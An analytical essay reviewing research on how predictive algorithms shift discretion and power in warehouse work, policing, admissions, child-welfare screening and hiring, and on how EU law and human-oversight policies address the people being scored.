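The system's record can differ from what a worker actually did, and a person then has to resolve the difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that the target is 100 items an hour. A worker meets it for nine and a half hours of a ten-hour shift and spends the other half hour clearing a jam. She has handled 950 items, so her recorded rate is 95 an hour. She knows that she met the target whenever she could work, but the record shows a shortfall, which stands unless a manager accepts her explanation. Her position resembles that of the benefit claimant who had to rebut a suspected overpayment. Cheon and Erickson found that the tracking and its discrepancies tended to reduce workers and their labour to numbers.

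Workers responded with what they called "tricks". Cheon and Erickson interpret these through Michael Burawoy's idea of a work game. In the factory where Burawoy worked and did his research, machine operators competed to beat their quotas. Winning made a dull shift bearable, but it also raised output for the company. Cheon and Erickson therefore avoid treating resistance and consent as opposites. They distinguish resistance that includes consent, which can be active or passive, from resistance that does not.

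The game fills a gap in Braverman's analysis, which deliberately left out workers' attitudes. It also limits how complete the extraction Hong describes can be. A worker who finds a trick regains some control over how she meets the rate but none over the rate itself, and each successful trick makes the rate a little easier to live with. Sandhu and Fussey's officers, who planned to leave the app running and ignore it, were playing a similar game, though their jobs were much safer.

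### What prediction adds to a quota

Amazon could do all this with a stopwatch. It measures how fast workers go and requires them to meet a set rate, so it isn't obvious that the study is about prediction. Hong could answer that any quota includes a forecast. An employer who sets a rate of 100 items an hour predicts that a worker can handle 100, and penalizes her if the prediction is wrong. This is a fair description, but it applies equally to Taylor's factories and does not show what newer predictive systems add.

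Predictions also let managers act before a worker has done anything. After a slow morning, a worker can tell her manager about a jam that held her up. But if software predicts that she will fall behind next month, or leave before the holiday rush, the manager may give her fewer shifts before anything has happened that she could explain. Forecasts of customer demand can also set the pace of a whole building from hour to hour, using information the workers don't have. Cheon and Erickson's evidence most directly concerns tracking, rates and managers' interventions, so it supports Hong's account of measurement better than his claim about prediction.

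Hard conditions in these warehouses may also have causes other than software. Cornell University's *Fast deliveries worsen conditions for e-commerce warehouse workers* (2026) reports research that found harsher conditions in e-commerce fulfilment centres than in traditional warehouses, and attributes them to customers' demand for cheap goods delivered quickly. A firm that promises next-day delivery has a reason to push its workers whatever software it owns, and the software may only make the pushing more precise. The studies that Cheon and Erickson review suggest that algorithmic monitoring works best on people who are unused to stable employment and have few other jobs to go to. *The Militarization of Employment Relations* (2025), on Black workers at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, connects surveillance there to the region's history of racialised labour exploitation and policing,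 which is another reason to doubt that the technology alone explains the control.

The policing researchers talked mainly to police officers, officials and software companies, who use or supply prediction. They can show how discretion shifted within a department, but they have to infer what residents lost from officers' accounts. Cheon and Erickson talked to warehouse workers, so they have direct evidence of what it is like to work under a rate. But they could not observe work before and after a new system arrived, as researchers could in the Los Angeles police divisions that adopted systems midway through the fieldwork. Amazon's warehouses have been full of tracking technology for years, which makes it hard to say what workers there could decide before.

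These studies provide good support for Hong's premise about measurement. His claim that discretion becomes concentrated in clients needs more qualification, because patrol officers and their commanders were competing for that discretion. None of the research can establish that prediction is *mainly* a means of extraction. Brayne, Sandhu and Fussey, Marciniak, and Cheon and Erickson drew on a total of 138 people, in organisations they chose partly for being ahead of others in using data. Amazon employs an estimated 29 per cent of American warehouse workers, according to the UIC Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points* (2023), so even a perfect account of Amazon would leave out most of the industry. Interviews can show how a score changes a decision, but finding out how often would take a survey of many workplaces and police forces that includes the people affected by those decisions.

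## Human oversight, accountability and the case for limiting discretion

Taking discretion away from people can be good when they use it to discriminate. An employer who rejects a woman can say that another candidate interviewed better, and may believe it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination would be easier to prove if software took part in such choices and the law required good records. Their argument challenges the view that losing human discretion is a harm. Hong's abstract describes how prediction shifts power but proposes no rules, so any conclusions about regulation are inferences from his thesis.

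### Why software can be easier to inspect than a person

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish a "trainer" from the "screener" it produces. The trainer is a program that takes past records and an objective, such as finding the applicants who will bring in the most revenue, and the screener is a program that scores new applicants. An investigator can't tell what the screener will do by reading its code, but she can run it and see whether changing one detail of an application changes the score. She can also look up which data the developers used and which objective they set. A manager is harder to examine because he may lie about his reasons or not know them.

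Suppose a screening algorithm trained to predict revenue passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. An investigator retrains it to predict customers' ratings instead, and it passes 45 men and 40 women. The choice of objective therefore accounts for 15 points of the original 20-point gap. She can then ask why the employer chose revenue, and whether its managers had been giving men the more lucrative sales territories. If a manager had screened the applicants using his own judgment, she would have only the original pass rates.

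The people scored may gain a great deal. Using data on pretrial decisions in New York, Kleinberg and colleagues report that better predictions would in principle let courts jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten of the jail's inmates, would benefit most. The result comes from a simulation, and real judges may not follow the predictions. But a defendant awaiting trial at home controls far more of his life than one in a cell, so a critic of Hong could fairly say that prediction here gives discretion to the people scored.

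### Who can use the records

The argument depends on the law requiring developers to store the training data and everything else that went into the algorithm, and to open it to examination. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They want the records kept for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side hands over evidence. An applicant therefore benefits if she suspects discrimination and can pay for a lawyer and an expert, but she has no reason to sue if she never learns that software scored her.

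Inspection also addresses a narrower complaint than Hong's. A warehouse rate that applies equally to men and women may pass every test for discrimination, but a worker who lost half an hour to a jam must still explain the shortfall. Kleinberg and colleagues, like Hong, focus on the people who build an algorithm and the choices they make, which they call its "Achilles' heel". They want the law to regulate those choices, while Hong's thesis also raises the question of who should make them.

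Fixed rules also limit officials' discretion, and they don't require prediction. Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a score for each applicant's risk of an accident. Neither system leaves an official much room for favouritism. Under the age limit, though, a 15-year-old knows when she can apply for a licence, while under the score her parents can't plan when to buy a car or whether to move somewhere without a school bus. The score gives the state more information about young drivers but leaves them less able to predict their own next year. A reader persuaded by Hong could therefore prefer a published rule to both the caseworker's discretion and the score.

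### What experts did with scores in two universities

When officials keep discretion over a score, its effect depends partly on how they use that discretion. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment at a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to estimate each applicant's chance of admission, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but on a scale of one to ten they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

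Lee and colleagues measured what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

AS = E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)].

*Y* is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, *H* is the higher of the two scores, and *L* is the lower. The average covers the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed. If officers simply followed the scores, AS would be well above zero. The estimate was 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

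Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment doesn't show whether officers ignored the scores or took them seriously but discounted small differences. Nor does it show how officers would have decided without a score, because every applicant had one. The university used the scores to direct officers' attention, never as a cut-off, and staff who must justify departing from a score may well behave differently.

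In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied college advising at Georgia State University, using records from a randomised trial of 1,037 students who entered in 2016. The 520 students in the treatment group worked with specially trained advisers. The advisers, but not the students, could see a software estimate of each student's academic risk. After six years the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7 per cent, but none of the other ten institutions in the wider trial showed a significant benefit.

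Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers had contributed anything the software couldn't. They paired students whose administrative records were nearly identical and swapped the advisers' interventions between them in the data. If the advice drew on nothing outside the records and had no effect on the student, the swaps should not change how well it predicted her later results. The swaps did change this for five of the 20 kinds of advice. Those five made up 5,615 of the advisers' 8,385 interventions (67 per cent), which Schechtman and colleagues describe as potentially "expertly targeted".

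The figure is generous because it counts every use of a kind of advice once that kind passes the test. Advice can also pass for mundane reasons. For example, a student who asks about next term's timetable probably means to come back, whatever her adviser tells her. The advisers' notes are more persuasive because they mention money troubles and personal circumstances missing from the records, which the advisers mostly learned about by talking to students. A student who can explain why she is failing a course keeps some of what Hong calls discretion, though she can't dispute a risk estimate that she can't see.

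Judges' discretion has had less welcome results in Kentucky, where a bail reform tied a recommended decision to each defendant's risk score. Lee and colleagues summarise research by Alex Albright, which found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, quotes Megan Stevenson's alternative explanation. She found that judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, while Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. On either account, white defendants gained more because of how judges responded to the scores.

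### The Allegheny tool and the final click

Many laws nonetheless rely on a person to make the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that people are mostly bad at this oversight, because they follow an algorithm's wrong advice and override its good advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably help, and can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong.

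Green also objects that the promise of a human check makes a bad tool look safe to buy and then shifts the blame when the tool fails. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

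One of Green's main examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. The county has answered critics by saying that supervisors have "full discretion" over these decisions.

Officials' own decisions partly determine the outcome the tool predicts. The county cares about maltreatment, but Wang and colleagues list the outcomes in the data as foster placement and repeated referrals. If officials have been quick to separate poor families, the records will make poor families look dangerous. A worker can disagree with a particular score, but her decision doesn't change which outcomes the tool predicts.

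Allegheny also provides some of the best evidence for human judgement, which counts against Green's general verdict. In one study that Lee and colleagues review, and that Green cites as an exception, call workers were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed an incorrect estimate of risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another, workers' decisions reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. This suggests that a worker's freedom to disagree with the tool can matter a good deal to families.

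A worker who makes the final decision may still exercise less judgement than "full discretion" implies. In experiments that Green reviews, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to put more weight on risk and less on other considerations in simulated cases. A score can therefore influence a worker before she considers whether to override it. Like the English police officers, she also has to answer for ignoring a high score if something goes wrong.

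Even a screener with excellent judgement doesn't give the family a say. Suppose a neighbour reports that a mother leaves her son alone in the evenings, when his aunt is with him. A careful screener may find the report weak and override a high score, but the mother, like the woman on the English most-wanted list, depends on an official happening to doubt the file. If the county told her about the report, she could mention the aunt, but in a serious case warning her could endanger the child. An early right of reply is therefore riskier here than in a dispute about shifts. A right to see and correct the file afterwards might be the most that a county could safely offer.

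### Tools that fail and tools that pass an audit

Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", which are the developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They test eight tools, including Allegheny's, against seven objections and find concrete or partial evidence for every objection in every case. Some of that evidence is circumstantial because the companies disclose so little.

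The objection about appeals in "Against Predictive Optimization" is the closest to Hong's argument. To contest a score, a person needs the data behind it, an explanation, and somebody with the authority to correct a mistake. Providing these takes staff, whose wages use up the savings that made the tool attractive. None of the eight tools the paper examines seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of whom had no way to correct the false data behind the accusation. The scandal brought down the government.

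Wang and colleagues set aside objections to the institutions that use these tools, because no single official can act on a demand to overhaul criminal justice. Their argument is practical, since a court administrator can compare a product with what its seller promised and cancel the contract. But cancelling may then be enough to satisfy the argument. Oregon withdrew a tool similar to Allegheny's after critics published evidence of racial bias in Allegheny's. Oregon's families presumably went back to caseworkers' unaided judgement, with no more say than before. If Hong is right about power, scrapping a bad tool stops one means of extraction but gives the people it targeted nothing new. His thesis also covers crime maps such as PredPol's, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their category because the forecasts concern places rather than individuals.

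Narayanan, who also worked on that paper, has since made a related criticism of research on algorithmic fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Narayanan argues that even if the reporters had found no such difference, it would still be an open question whether a court may lock people up for crimes they have not committed.

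The same gap appears in hiring, where vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits. As far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent testers check whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when investigators digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Even if such a tool treated every racial group alike, Narayanan would object that candidates have to perform for a machine and guess what it will score highly. Employers use these tools mostly for poorly paid work in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on the people least able to refuse, and an audit of a single product will miss this. Narayanan attributes many of the remaining harms to a lack of explanations and appeals, and others to disputes over goals that belong in democratic politics.

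### What European law gives the person scored

Regulation could help people subject to algorithmic decisions by giving them notice, reasons, an appeal, a right to refuse, or a say in what the system measures. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is fairly close to a right to refuse. It restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and where it allows them, people can usually demand human review. But the review comes after the decision, and Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or money to pursue it.

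Green also warns that an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. Under regulators' guidance, rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A decision probably still falls outside Article 22 if an official gives the score only moderate weight.

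The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. This oversight duty gives powers to the staff of the organisation using the system, but by itself gives none to the people the system is used to make decisions about. Under other parts of the Act, organisations must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation. The Act doesn't give them an appeal on the merits. Narayanan calls the Act's approach to accountability comprehensive but doubts whether it will lead to more than "compliance theater".

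Most of these protections do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's ban on some crime prediction, which has applied since February 2025, gives targets more protection. It prohibits the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime when the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. People it protects don't have to show that the prediction was wrong or biased. The Act's preamble appeals to the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on what they have actually done. This is close to Hong's concern, though the lawmakers didn't take it from him. But the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, and the word "solely"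 leaves a gap here as well. The ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime, so a police force might try to keep a points list like the one in Los Angeles by having an officer review each name.

None of these rules lets targets help decide what a system measures. Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, would come closer. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that any human check on it works, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. This would at least slow the growing pressure, which Hong described in 2020, to predict every social problem. But most voters in a county will never be the subject of a call to the child-abuse hotline, and they may happily approve a tool for use on those who will.

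A survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, which Narayanan discusses, asked respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Their answers supplied values for the harms of a needless detention (*a*) and a mistaken release (*b*) in the formula for detention. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.
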